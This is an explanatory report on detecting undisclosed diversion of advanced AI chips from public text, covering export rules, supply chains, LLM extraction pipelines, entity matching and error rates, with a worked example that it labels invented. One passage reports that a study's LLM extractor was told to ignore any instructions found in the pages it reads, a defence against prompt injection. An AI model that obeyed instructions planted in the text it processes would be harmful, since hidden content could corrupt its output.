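# Using public text to detect undisclosed diversion of advanced chips

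## Chip diversion and what public text can show

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. Some of these chips still reach restricted buyers, often after a first sale to a company elsewhere. *Diversion* means sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. It is undisclosed if no party to the deal and no authority has announced it. Anyone outside government who wants to find undisclosed diversion has to start from *public text*, meaning written material that outsiders can read or buy, such as news reports, company web pages, calls for tenders, shipping descriptions, company registers and court filings.

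Journalists and researchers search this material for the details needed to build a *transfer record*, a structured entry listing who supplied which chips to whom, how many, when, by what route and on what evidence. Software can do part of this reading. Computer scientists have tested automated extraction on ordinary supply links between companies, and investigators have found likely diversion in tenders and trade data. But no published study appears to have run a complete automated pipeline against confirmed cases of chip diversion and counted the hits and misses.

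### The chips and the rules

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out enormous numbers of calculations at once. Training or running an AI model consists largely of such calculations. Few companies can make these chips, and they need a scarce, specialised kind of memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Californian company Nvidia designs the chips most relevant to this report, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

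Chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count can mislead, so analysts often convert counts to *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By Nvidia's published peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic, an H200 counts as one H100, and an H20, a weaker model that Nvidia made for China, counts as about 0.15. A report of 10,000 diverted chips could therefore mean 10,000 H100-equivalents if they were H200s, or 1,500 if they were H20s. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory. It understates the value of the H200, which has more memory than the H100, and of the H20, whose fast memory suits it to running trained models.

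The US government imposed the restrictions for both military and economic reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it wants to keep its lead in advanced computing and slow China's progress, and it worries about China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology to military use.

The relevant chip controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed two models for China that fell just below the thresholds, the A800 and H800, by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023, BIS began to use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, processing power per unit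 of chip area) to decide which chips needed a licence, and the new criteria covered both models. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the revised rule.

The H20 needed a licence from April 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, but a Congressional Research Service table gives May. The discrepancy matters because the date of a sale can determine whether it was lawful. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales again, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

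In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is on paper more than six times as fast as the H20. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes in detail. Sellers must screen their buyers and have the chips independently tested in the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they enter.

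In 2026, deliveries of US AI chips to China fell far short of the number licensed. A House committee counted approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in mid-July a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Beijing had been restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

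These figures are hard to reconcile. If the US$2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost US$4,000. CNAS cites a smuggled order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for US$120 million, or US$50,000 a chip. Neither the servers nor the smuggler's margin can account for a gap that wide. Perhaps many of the sales fell outside the quarter, or Nvidia had not yet booked them, or one of the counts is wrong. Officials and executives discuss this licensed trade in public, yet an outsider still cannot work out how many chips went where.

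Since 19 November 2026, when the newest change took effect, BIS has required licences for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying users with US headquarters. After four years of such revisions, a document that places an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre proves little by itself, because whether the chip needed a licence to get there depends on the model, the date and the buyer.

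### From designer to data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps the lawful sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which mount the chips in complete machines, or go through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors seldom sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. The chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use the machines or rent them out. By then, invoices usually list servers, commonly with eight chips in each, so a document about a large chip sale may not mention chips.

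Chips can leave this chain at any resale. CNAS's model of how smuggling probably works assumes two main routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, a real cloud provider in a third country, set up as a front, buys in bulk from a server builder or chip company and re-exports part of the order. The model's median estimate is about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Prosecutions suggest that diversion can also start earlier in the chain. In one case that Morrison Foerster summarises, the defendants allegedly passed chips off as meant for American customers, which would make the first sale look domestic.

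Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are legally responsible for what a reseller does with the goods only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. BIS guidance, however, requires them to look into warning signs and forbids them to avoid learning the facts. Resellers abroad are liable too, but enforcing that may take another government's help. Nvidia relies on the knowledge standard in its own defence. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has conceded to Congress that some chips ended up in China but says the company did not know.

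Every leg of the journey produces paperwork: commercial invoices, warehouse logs, and bills of lading, which describe a cargo and the parties to its shipment. Exporters must also file shipment details electronically with the US government before the goods leave. Outsiders could learn much from those filings, but the government keeps them confidential. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that BIS, which used to publish annual reports on trade with China, had issued none since 2022.

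Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of private paperwork as low in effectiveness, even for auditors who can follow a chip from manufacturer to final facility, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Public text contains much less information than that paperwork, but it has one advantage in that some of it comes from people who had no part in the false declaration, such as reporters, registry clerks and buyers who simply wanted a server.

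### What counts as diversion

A shipment may be unannounced, have a final user whom nobody outside the deal can name, or be illegal. These are separate facts, and a document can establish one without establishing the others.

Most shipments are never publicly announced. Companies have no general duty to publish what they buy, and export filings are confidential, so the absence of a press release about a shipment of servers is normal and only weak evidence of wrongdoing.

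In other cases the shipment is known but the *end user*, the organisation that ultimately uses the chips, is not. A trade record might show servers arriving at a freight company in Singapore, which has little use for them itself. The buyer, the payer and the named recipient can be three separate firms, none of them the end user. Avellar and Grunewald's scheme separates the tasks of checking a chip's location, who acquires it and what it does. A chip can be at its authorised address and still serve a forbidden customer. *Transshipment*, moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, makes the end user harder to identify, but it is often lawful. The licensed H200 trade depends on it, since the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing before going to China.

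Whether a transfer was illegal depends on the rules in force at the time. These rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. A violation does not always involve diversion. An exporter who openly ships controlled chips to China without a licence breaks the law but declares the true destination. Public text can make a violation look likely, but it can rarely establish that no licence existed, because BIS does not publish its licence files.

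### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on them over the internet from a data centre abroad. For years, US export regulations did not cover this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

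The November 2026 rule narrows that position. Its aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipment. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to firms headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents. Data centres that provided that much before the rule have 90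 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

Renting can therefore now involve a violation, but it is still not physical diversion and leaves different traces. No chip crosses a border when the customer logs in, so there is no shipping description to find. A news story that a Chinese firm trains its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia is evidence about access, and it would have to report that servers left Malaysia for China to be evidence about diversion. Access and diversion are easiest to confuse when a cloud provider rents out some of its chips and ships others onward, which is one of the routes in the CNAS model.

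### Who writes the texts

A chip transfer has several stages. A buyer wants chips, a supplier agrees to provide them, the chips travel, they arrive at a site, and someone uses them. Different people write about different stages, for their own reasons.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Part of a transfer it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | Journalists, from documents and often unnamed sources | Any stage, most often contract or arrival |
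| Company pages and sales listings | Sellers, data-centre operators, customers | Intent (stock on offer); arrival or use (claimed capacity) |
| Tenders (procurement notices) | Public buyers, such as universities and state bodies | Intent in a call for bids; contract in an award notice |
| Shipping descriptions | Exporters, carriers, customs agents | Movement; sometimes arrival in a country |
| Company registers | Companies, in filings to a government registry | No stage directly; who owns and runs the parties |
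| Court filings | Prosecutors, litigants, judges | Potentially every stage, long afterwards |

The middle column matters as much as the last, because a writer's incentives affect how reliable the text is. Sellers gain by exaggerating their stock. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with stock that implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, and called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A university that asks for bids on a server with eight H100s has less reason to make anything up, but it may never get the server. The party that writes the shipping description has the most to lose if the description is accurate.

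Court filings are the most detailed of these texts and usually the last to appear. In the American prosecution known as Operation Gatekeeper, the shipments allegedly began in 2023, but the Justice Department did not announce the case until December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster. Because the announcement made the diversion public, a fair test of the other five kinds of text would consider only what a careful reader could have found in the two years before it.

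## How text is turned into a transfer record

There is too much public text that might contain evidence of chip diversion for anyone to read it all, so researchers split the work into steps and automate most of them. Software searches for pages, saves them and discards the irrelevant ones. It then extracts names and quantities, works out who supplied whom, and enters the result in a fixed set of fields. Later steps match different names for the same firm and merge repeated reports of the same deal, and people check the output. The fullest public descriptions of such pipelines concern other subjects, such as business ties between AI companies and Chinese state lending. Most of their methods can be applied to chips, but some shortcuts that are reasonable for those subjects would discard the cases most important for detecting diversion.

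The following news report is invented, as are both companies in it. It goes through every step below.

> SINGAPORE, 14 March 2025. Tamarin Systems has agreed to supply Bright Ridge Cloud with 64 servers containing Nvidia H200 chips, two people with knowledge of the deal said. The servers, worth about US$20 million, are due at Bright Ridge's data centre in Johor, Malaysia, by the end of June. Tamarin distributes servers for several manufacturers.

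### Finding the pages

A search can start from company names or from products. Two papers started from names. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) combined the names of 36 AI developers with terms such as "partnership", "agreement" and "acquisition", and ended up with about 9,700 organisations. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) paired the names of 130,685 Chinese firms with five Chinese phrases, including the equivalents of "major suppliers" and "key customers".

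Company names are poor search terms for finding diversion, because the intermediary may be a company nobody has heard of. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a search that used product terms instead, including "A100 Cluster" and "H100 Cluster". It covered more than 20,000 web pages and produced about 2,500 possible AI supercomputers after duplicates were removed. A similar search could find the Bright Ridge story through the word "H200". It would miss a story that mentioned only "AI servers", so the list of terms also needs server model names and Chinese expressions such as 智算中心, "intelligent computing centre".

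Search engines favour popular and recent pages. To reach older ones, Cen and colleagues repeated their queries for each month since November 2022, and the supercomputer search covered 12 days at a time. Cen and colleagues searched in English, which would miss much of the Chinese-language trade press. In *Tracking Loans and Grants from China to Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries*, Parks, Escobar and colleagues (2025) describe how their group, AidData, at the American university William & Mary, searches in English, Chinese and the borrowing country's own language. For news, it searches for some form of "China" close to some form of the borrower's name, together with a word such as "loan" or "grant". A similar search for chips might look for "H200" close to "Malaysia" or "Johor", together with "supply", "order" or "deliver".

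A program then visits each address and saves the text. This often fails because many sites have paywalls, login pages or defences against automated visitors. Fukada and Mizuno tried to fetch 12,704 pages and could process only 8,419. For their main run they relied on the search engine's short summary of each page, which takes much less computing to process but contains far fewer relationships. A summary of the Bright Ridge story might well include its first sentence but omit its last, which identifies Tamarin as a distributor.

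Most search results are useless. AidData trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on articles that its staff had already marked as relevant or irrelevant. The classifier processes about 115,000 search results an hour. Staff read whatever it labels relevant, along with the results of smaller searches that bypass it, which still comes to about 48,000 articles for each year of lending. Later steps can remove irrelevant articles but can't recover relevant ones that the classifier discarded, so it makes sense to filter loosely at this stage.

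Size limits are riskier. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* sets a minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents for computer clusters dating from after 2024, which is reasonable for cataloguing the world's largest clusters. But the Bright Ridge order, at eight chips a server, comes to 512 H100-equivalents and would not qualify. Neither would most of the small shell-company purchases that CNAS assumes in its smuggling model.

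### Reading a page

*Entity extraction* marks the names, amounts and dates in a text. In the Bright Ridge story it should mark Tamarin Systems, Bright Ridge Cloud and Nvidia as companies, the H200 as a product, and Singapore, Johor and Malaysia as places, along with the number of servers, the price and the two dates. *Relation extraction* then works out how the named entities are related. Tamarin is the seller and Bright Ridge is the buyer. Nvidia designed the chips but is not a party to the deal. A crude program that linked any two companies in the same sentence would wrongly record a sale from Nvidia to Bright Ridge.

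Recent pipelines usually give both jobs to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Cen and colleagues instruct their LLM not to infer a tie just because two entities are mentioned together, and not to add outside knowledge. They also tell it to copy out one or two exact excerpts as evidence and to ignore any instructions in the page. They run the extraction twice on every document.

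The model then fills in the fields of the record. Developers can force an LLM to return entries in the right format, but Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* that a correct format does not show that the document supports the entries. They extract records of floods, earthquakes and other disasters from a United Nations archive, and their rules exclude publication dates and accept only places that the disaster directly affected.

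The Bright Ridge story could lead to similar mistakes. The newspaper published it on 14 March, but the companies may have signed earlier. The reporter filed it from Singapore, but nothing in the text shows that the servers will pass through there, so the correct entry for the shipment's origin is a blank.

Suppose that at this step the software wrongly enters the status as "delivered" and the delivery date as 30 June 2025, when Tamarin has only agreed to supply the servers. Labels designed for another purpose make this mistake more likely. Cen and colleagues classify relationships as established, proposed or ended. They mark as established a report that Amazon "has agreed to invest" in the AI developer Anthropic, which is reasonable because an agreement creates a business tie. They mark as proposed a plan by the Chinese internet company ByteDance to buy about US$14 billion of Nvidia chips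 if it could get H200s. Under this scheme, an agreed order for servers counts as established even before any chips arrive. A transfer record therefore needs separate labels for chips that have been discussed, ordered, shipped and received.

Real extraction errors can be stranger than this one. OpenSanctions maintains an open database of people and companies under sanctions or otherwise of interest to investigators. In *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, it describes mistakes its staff have found. An LLM dropped the "jr" from a name, which can turn one member of a family into another. It missed an alias that followed the words "doing business as". It created an entry for an unnamed suspect, with a placeholder for the name, despite instructions to leave out unnamed people. It also produced a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship with no basis in the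 source.

Simpler software makes different mistakes. One American regulator nearly always prints defendants' names in bold, but it also bolds some headings, so a rule that collects bold text can create a defendant called "Parallel Criminal Action", according to OpenSanctions' *Launching our enforcements collection*. The same account mentions the need to keep bystanders, such as the officials who announce a penalty, out of a database of offenders. A chip pipeline has the same problem with Nvidia, which appears in almost every story.

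Invented details probably harm chip records the most of all these errors. A reader can see when a quantity is missing, but a plausible invented number is counted in the total as if it were real.

### One firm, several names

Three days after the Singapore story, a Chinese-language business site in Malaysia (also invented) reports that 明岭云 will install 512 H200 chips in Johor and names Tamarin as the supplier. The software renders the buyer's name in Latin letters as "Mingling Cloud". *Entity resolution* must then match Mingling Cloud to Bright Ridge Cloud. The Chinese characters mean "bright", "ridge" and "cloud", but the romanised name doesn't show this.

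Fukada and Mizuno match names in three stages. They first strip legal endings such as "Inc." or its Chinese equivalents and look for identical names. Next they consult a table of aliases, built from Wikidata and the commercial company database Orbis, that links Chinese names with English names, abbreviations and former names. For the remaining names, they calculate a similarity score based on the letters two names share and their order. Bright Ridge would probably fail all three tests. The names are not identical, a small new company may have no entry in the alias table, and the two Latin spellings have little in common beyond "Cloud". The pipeline would then add the same company as a second firm. Fukada and Mizuno call name matching a bottleneck.

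It is just as easy to make the opposite error and merge two different companies. Without tone marks, 明灵云 also becomes "Mingling Cloud", and that could be an unrelated company in Shenzhen. If the pipeline keeps only the romanised names, it will merge the two and record a Malaysian order as Chinese. Keeping the original characters prevents this, and a company registration number is even better when one can be found.

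Context can settle some of these cases. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a procedure in which one LLM proposes a decision on each possible match and another looks for reasons to reject it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two records of Chinese politicians had the same name in characters, birth month and ethnicity. The second model rejected the match because one record listed a member of Ningxia's delegation to the National People's Congress and the other a member of Gansu's. In another case, conventional software gave two Austrian deputy councillors a similarity score of 0.97, although they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. The LLMs also make mistakes, and have had trouble recognising that a defence minister can later become prime minister. For Bright Ridge, the two stories share a supplier, a chip model and a location, which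 is a much better reason to match them than the spelling.

Cen and colleagues reduced a list of 15,406 names to 12,907 by matching similar spellings, then to 9,699 in a further review that also split some wrongly merged groups. In that review they merged DeepMind into Google, which suits a study of market power. For chip transfers, it is safer to keep a parent and its subsidiary separate and record the ownership in its own field, because an investigator may be looking for chips moving between the two.

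They then dropped every organisation with fewer than three entries, which was more than half of those remaining. This removes a lot of noise, including names that a model made up. It would also remove most shell companies, which may appear in public text once or not at all.

### One deal, several reports

Once the names are reconciled, the pipeline has two records of the same order, one for 64 servers and one for 512 chips. Each server holds eight chips, so the quantities match, but the pipeline has to convert servers to chips before it compares the records. Otherwise, it could treat them as separate deals and count 1,024 chips.

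No simple rule for merging entries works every time. Cen and colleagues combine entries that have the same parties, direction and type of relationship within a calendar month. Applied to chips, that rule would merge two separate orders placed in the same month and count one order twice if newspapers covered it in March and again in April. AidData relies more on staff, who search for duplicates at several stages and attach only one copy of an agency story that many outlets carry. When an agreement leads to a series of smaller loans, they link the smaller records to the larger one without counting the money twice. A framework order for servers with several deliveries needs the same treatment.

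Reports of the same deal often conflict. AidData ranks government documents highest, followed by sources from the organisations carrying out the project, with news and social media last. Whoever resolves a conflict has to explain the decision in the record. Fukada and Mizuno sort sources into five tiers, with companies' own websites first and official disclosures second. These rankings make sense for loans and ordinary trade, but a chip database would do better to rank sources separately for each field, because diversion works by putting false statements into official paperwork. For example, a customs declaration may be the worst source on who will use the servers, even if a government company register may be the best on who owns Bright Ridge.

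The pipeline also has to store *provenance*, the link from each entry back to the passage that supports it. A usable record includes the quotation, the date of retrieval and a saved copy of the page, because a web address can stop working or its page can change. When Cen and colleagues went back to the sources of 50 entries, two links no longer worked and a third page had lost the relevant sentence. Software can check whether the quotation occurs in the document. Andreozzi and colleagues ran this test on ten models and found that some often paraphrased. But a quotation can pass the test without supporting the entry. The words "has agreed to supply" occur in the Singapore story, but they contradict the entry "delivered" that the software attached to them.

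Publishing all of this may lead sources to disclose less. Epoch AI shares its full cluster dataset with only some researchers, in response to reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open.

### What people check

The most thorough method is to check every record. OpenSanctions does this for everything an LLM extracts, with the source and the extracted data shown side by side. Some of its datasets need a handful of corrections and others need hundreds. AidData also reviews every record, gives closer attention to those above US$100 million, and has a staff member recheck those above US$1 billion. This is a sensible use of limited time because errors in large deals distort the total most, but small deals get less scrutiny.

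In the Bright Ridge record, the reviewer compares each field with its quotation. The status is "delivered", but the quotation contains "has agreed to supply", so the reviewer changes the status to "ordered" and relabels the June date as the expected delivery. The original entry stays in the log because corrected mistakes can later help test the software. However, a reviewer who can already see the machine's answer may accept it too readily. The people who marked up 217 document excerpts for Andreozzi and colleagues worked without seeing the models' output, which avoids that problem but takes longer.

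When there are too many records to check, researchers can check a random sample. Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries against their sources and found 45 correct in all five of the fields they examined. They could not check four, including one whose source was in Russian. In the remaining entry, the software had marked an investment as proposed although the article described it as complete, the reverse of the Bright Ridge mistake. One error in 46 is about 2%, but with a sample this small the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. Checking extracted records also cannot reveal deals that the software failed to extract.

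Some judgements are hard enough that two people should make them separately. Suppose that two coders read the sources for 200 records and decide whether each text shows a delivery or only an order. They agree on 20 deliveries and 160 orders, and they disagree about the other 20 records, ten in each direction. Their agreement is 90%. But each of them has labelled 30 of the 200 as deliveries, and two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

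*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.61 suggests that the coders need clearer rules about what counts as a delivery.

Databases record the remaining doubt as a grade. Epoch AI records a cluster's status, such as existing or planned, separately from the certainty that it exists roughly as described. Epoch AI says that when it estimates a missing detail, it explains how and lowers the certainty where warranted. AidData scores each record's sources from 1, for news reports alone, to 5, for at least two official sources, and treats scores of 3 or below as potentially unreliable. An LLM can also grade its own confidence, but Andreozzi and colleagues caution that this grade is not a calibrated probability. Records that a model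 marks as 90% certain may be wrong far more than 10% of the time.

The grade should rise if a second independent source supports the record. The Chinese-language story about 明岭云 does not qualify because it credits the Singapore newspaper. The database therefore holds two articles but only one piece of reporting, which depends on two unnamed people. A photograph of the servers in Johor, or a notice on Bright Ridge's own website, would be stronger evidence than ten more articles that repeat the first.

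The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Tamarin Systems, a distributor | First and last sentences of the Singapore story |
| Recipient | Bright Ridge Cloud (明岭云) | Both stories; a person confirmed the match |
| End user | Unknown | Bright Ridge may rent out the servers or resell them |
| Item and quantity | 64 servers with 512 Nvidia H200 chips | Both stories, at eight chips a server |
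| Status | Ordered | "has agreed to supply"; reviewer corrected "delivered" |
| Dates | Story published 14 March 2025; delivery expected by end of June | Singapore story |
| Route | Origin unknown; destination Johor, Malaysia | Singapore story |
| Sources | Two articles, one original report | Saved copies of both pages |
| Confidence | Moderate for the order; no evidence of delivery | Unnamed sources; no independent confirmation |

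### Precision, recall and rare diversions

Two measures describe how well a pipeline works. *Precision* is the share of its results that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all true cases that it finds. With TP for true positives (correct results), FP for false positives (wrong results) and FN for false negatives (true cases that it missed):

*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*

*recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

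Both measures depend on what counts as correct. An extracted record of the Bright Ridge order is correct if it matches the news story, but a diversion flag on that record would be correct only if the chips were actually diverted. A pipeline can be very good at extracting records and poor at detecting diversion, largely because diversion is rare among ordinary trade.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 accurate transfer records, 50 of which describe diversions. A filter catches 80% of the diversions and wrongly flags 2% of the other transfers. It therefore finds 40 diversions, misses ten, and flags 199 of the 9,950 ordinary transfers. Only 40 of its 239 flags are correct, a precision of about 17%. If each flag takes an investigator one day to check, checking them all would take about a working year, and about five of every six days would be spent investigating innocent companies.

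Accuracy is a misleading measure of this filter. It classifies 97.9% of the transfers correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

Reducing the share of ordinary transfers that the filter flags from 2% to 0.4% would raise its precision to 50%, whereas catching all 50 diversions would raise it only to 20%. Investigators could also apply a second test to the 239 flagged transfers. If that test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 32 diversions and about four false alarms. In practice, the two tests often make the same mistakes. For example, a freight company that receives servers on behalf of a customer may look suspicious in both a shipping description and a company register, for the same innocent reason.

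The filter's precision also depends on how many of the transfers are diversions, which nobody knows. If 500 of the 10,000 were diversions, the same filter would have a precision of about 68%. Its recall is even harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of true diversions to compare with. Recall is easier to measure for extraction, since people can read a set of documents in full and see what the software missed.

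### From record to lead

Even a perfect record of the Bright Ridge order would not show diversion. The record includes the planned destination reported by a newspaper, but not what the seller declared to the authorities, and no one has yet seen the servers in Johor or anywhere else.

A transfer record with perfect provenance can still be wrong if its source document is false. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business in October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than US$300 million of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore to China with false paperwork about their end users. A transfer record based on such paperwork would list the false end user in the correct field and support it with an exact quotation.

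Further facts, such as ownership, can turn a record into a lead, meaning a case that deserves an investigator's time. AidData records where a borrower's project takes place separately from where the borrower is incorporated, and it looks for parent owners with more than 25% of the shares. If the Malaysian company register showed that a firm in Hangzhou owned 60% of Bright Ridge, the investment might be lawful, but a Chinese end user would become more plausible. The parent's location can also affect whether the sale needed a licence.

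An analyst can also check whether the Johor site has enough power. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 64 servers need around 640 kilowatts before any cooling. If planning documents show that the site has a supply of 200 kilowatts, it can't run most of them. Bright Ridge may be about to expand the site, or it may never have meant to install all the servers there.

The weight such a fact deserves depends on how often it also turns up in ordinary deals. In the example of 10,000 transfers, the odds that a flagged transfer is a diversion are 40 to 199, or about one to five. A fact five times as common among diversions as among ordinary transfers would make the odds about even, if the filter had not already used it. Even odds justify phone calls and a visit to the site, but not a public accusation.

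Mismatched quantities can be the most telling evidence, but interpreting them depends heavily on the earlier steps. Suppose that in July Bright Ridge advertises 160 H200s for rent. It ordered 512, so 352 are unaccounted for. Bright Ridge may have reserved them for a single customer or sent them elsewhere, or Tamarin may be late delivering them. If the record still listed the chips as "delivered", an investigator would have no reason to consider a late delivery, and would start looking for chips that might never have left the factory.

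## Tests of automated extraction on company and news text

The closest evidence on how well software could find diverted chips comes from studies of ordinary business text, where companies write fairly openly about their suppliers, customers and troubles. Five such studies give enough detail to judge. Their headline figures are good, but they can't simply be applied to a diversion pipeline. Some measure how much the text adds to a database, others measure how often a record matches its source, and only a few reflect what the software missed.

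### What text adds to databases

Fukada and Mizuno ran the largest test of supply links. It covered 130,685 Chinese firms, of which 4,509 were listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen and the rest were unlisted with revenue above US$130 million. For each firm and search phrase, they collected ten snippets (the search engine's page summaries) and used a language model to extract the firm's partners from them. They compared the results with CSMAR, a commercial database of the suppliers and customers that listed Chinese companies name in their annual reports. For the listed firms, the model extracted 61,086 relationships, 9.3 times the 6,534 in CSMAR.

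That ratio is less impressive than it looks. Annual reports typically name only a company's main partners, such as its top five suppliers and top five customers, so CSMAR's total is easy to exceed. CSMAR's records cover suppliers and customers, but the snippet network also appears to include partnerships and ties within corporate groups, since Fukada and Mizuno say they removed only relationships of unknown type. Unmatched company names can also inflate the network's count.

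The ratio of 9.3 compares sizes and does not measure recall. Fukada and Mizuno do not report how many of CSMAR's 6,534 relationships turned up in the snippets, so the software could have found nearly all of them or very few.

Fukada and Mizuno did not measure precision either. They graded each source by type, and 54% of the relationships for listed firms have only sources of the lowest grade, which covers aggregators, forums and any site the software could not classify. Keeping only relationships with a source in the top three grades leaves 27,790, still 4.3 times as many as in CSMAR, while keeping only those found on companies' own websites leaves 327. They are right to warn against treating the grades as estimates of precision, because an obscure trade site may be accurate and a company may exaggerate its customer list.

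They also tested how much the snippets leave out by trying to download the full page behind every snippet for 100 randomly chosen listed companies. About a third of the pages were unusable, but the rest yielded 69,024 unique relationships, 19.8 times as many as the 3,488 from snippets. The full pages required 251 times as many input tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Input tokens per relationship rose from 558 to 7,079, or about 13-fold.

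Some of those extra relationships are probably not real supply links. Full text gave almost 700 relationships per company. Tax records, the nearest thing to a complete list of who trades with whom, show an average of 30 to 50 partners per firm (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*). Listed companies are bigger than average and should have more partners, so 700 is not impossible. But a long web page can name dozens of companies that never traded with each other, and without a precision figure, nobody can tell how much of the 19.8 is genuine.

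Fukada and Mizuno recommend screening widely with snippets and using full text only for the firms that look interesting, which is a sensible approach for a chip pipeline. They also stopped at the first ten search results, because they found that these gave 93% of the relationships that snippets from deeper searches would give. That limit saves a lot of money when the aim is to map an economy, but it is riskier for a chip pipeline, because a page about a small reseller is more likely to appear far down the results than near the top.

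An older test shows more clearly what databases lack. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether web text could reveal Chinese AI companies missing from commercial databases. The team came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the software company Amplyfi. This was before chatbots, so they trained two specialised models. One marked the names of organisations in 235,000 Chinese-language documents, and the other identified sentences describing an organisation's involvement in AI.

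The models produced about 30,000 apparent AI organisations. The researchers selected 3,156 of the more likely ones, and Chinese-speaking reviewers found 888 distinct companies among them. Many of the rest were products, organisations that weren't companies, or other names for a company already counted. The insurer Ping An and its units accounted for seven entries.

Of the 888 companies, 857 (97%) were already in Crunchbase or PEData, the two databases in the comparison. But only 184 (21%) had a label or description there that mentioned AI. The researchers looked closely at 40 of the other 704 and confirmed meaningful AI activity at 28, or 70%, which suggests about 490 overlooked AI companies in the sample. (A footnote in the CSET paper uses a rate of 79% and gets about 550, which doesn't match 28 out of 40.)

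So the web text added very few companies, but a lot of information about companies already in the databases. Chip intermediaries may well be similar. A trading firm in Singapore or Malaysia normally has to register before it can do business, so its name is probably already in a company database, but the database lacks any sign that the firm bought servers.

### How often an extracted link is right

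Cen and colleagues found that 45 of 50 rows sampled from their AI supply chain dataset were correct on all five fields. If the four rows they could not check count as wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the dataset's accuracy (roughly, the range of true rates that fit such a sample) is about 79% to 96%.

The choice of fields matters more than the width of the interval. The five fields checked were the article's title, which is hard to get wrong, the names of the two parties, the type of relationship and its status. The check did not cover direction, although the dataset has a field for it, so a row that swapped the seller and the buyer could have passed. It also did not cover dates, and the dataset has no separate field for quantities. The sample included every type of relationship, even competition, so it may have contained few or no chip sales.

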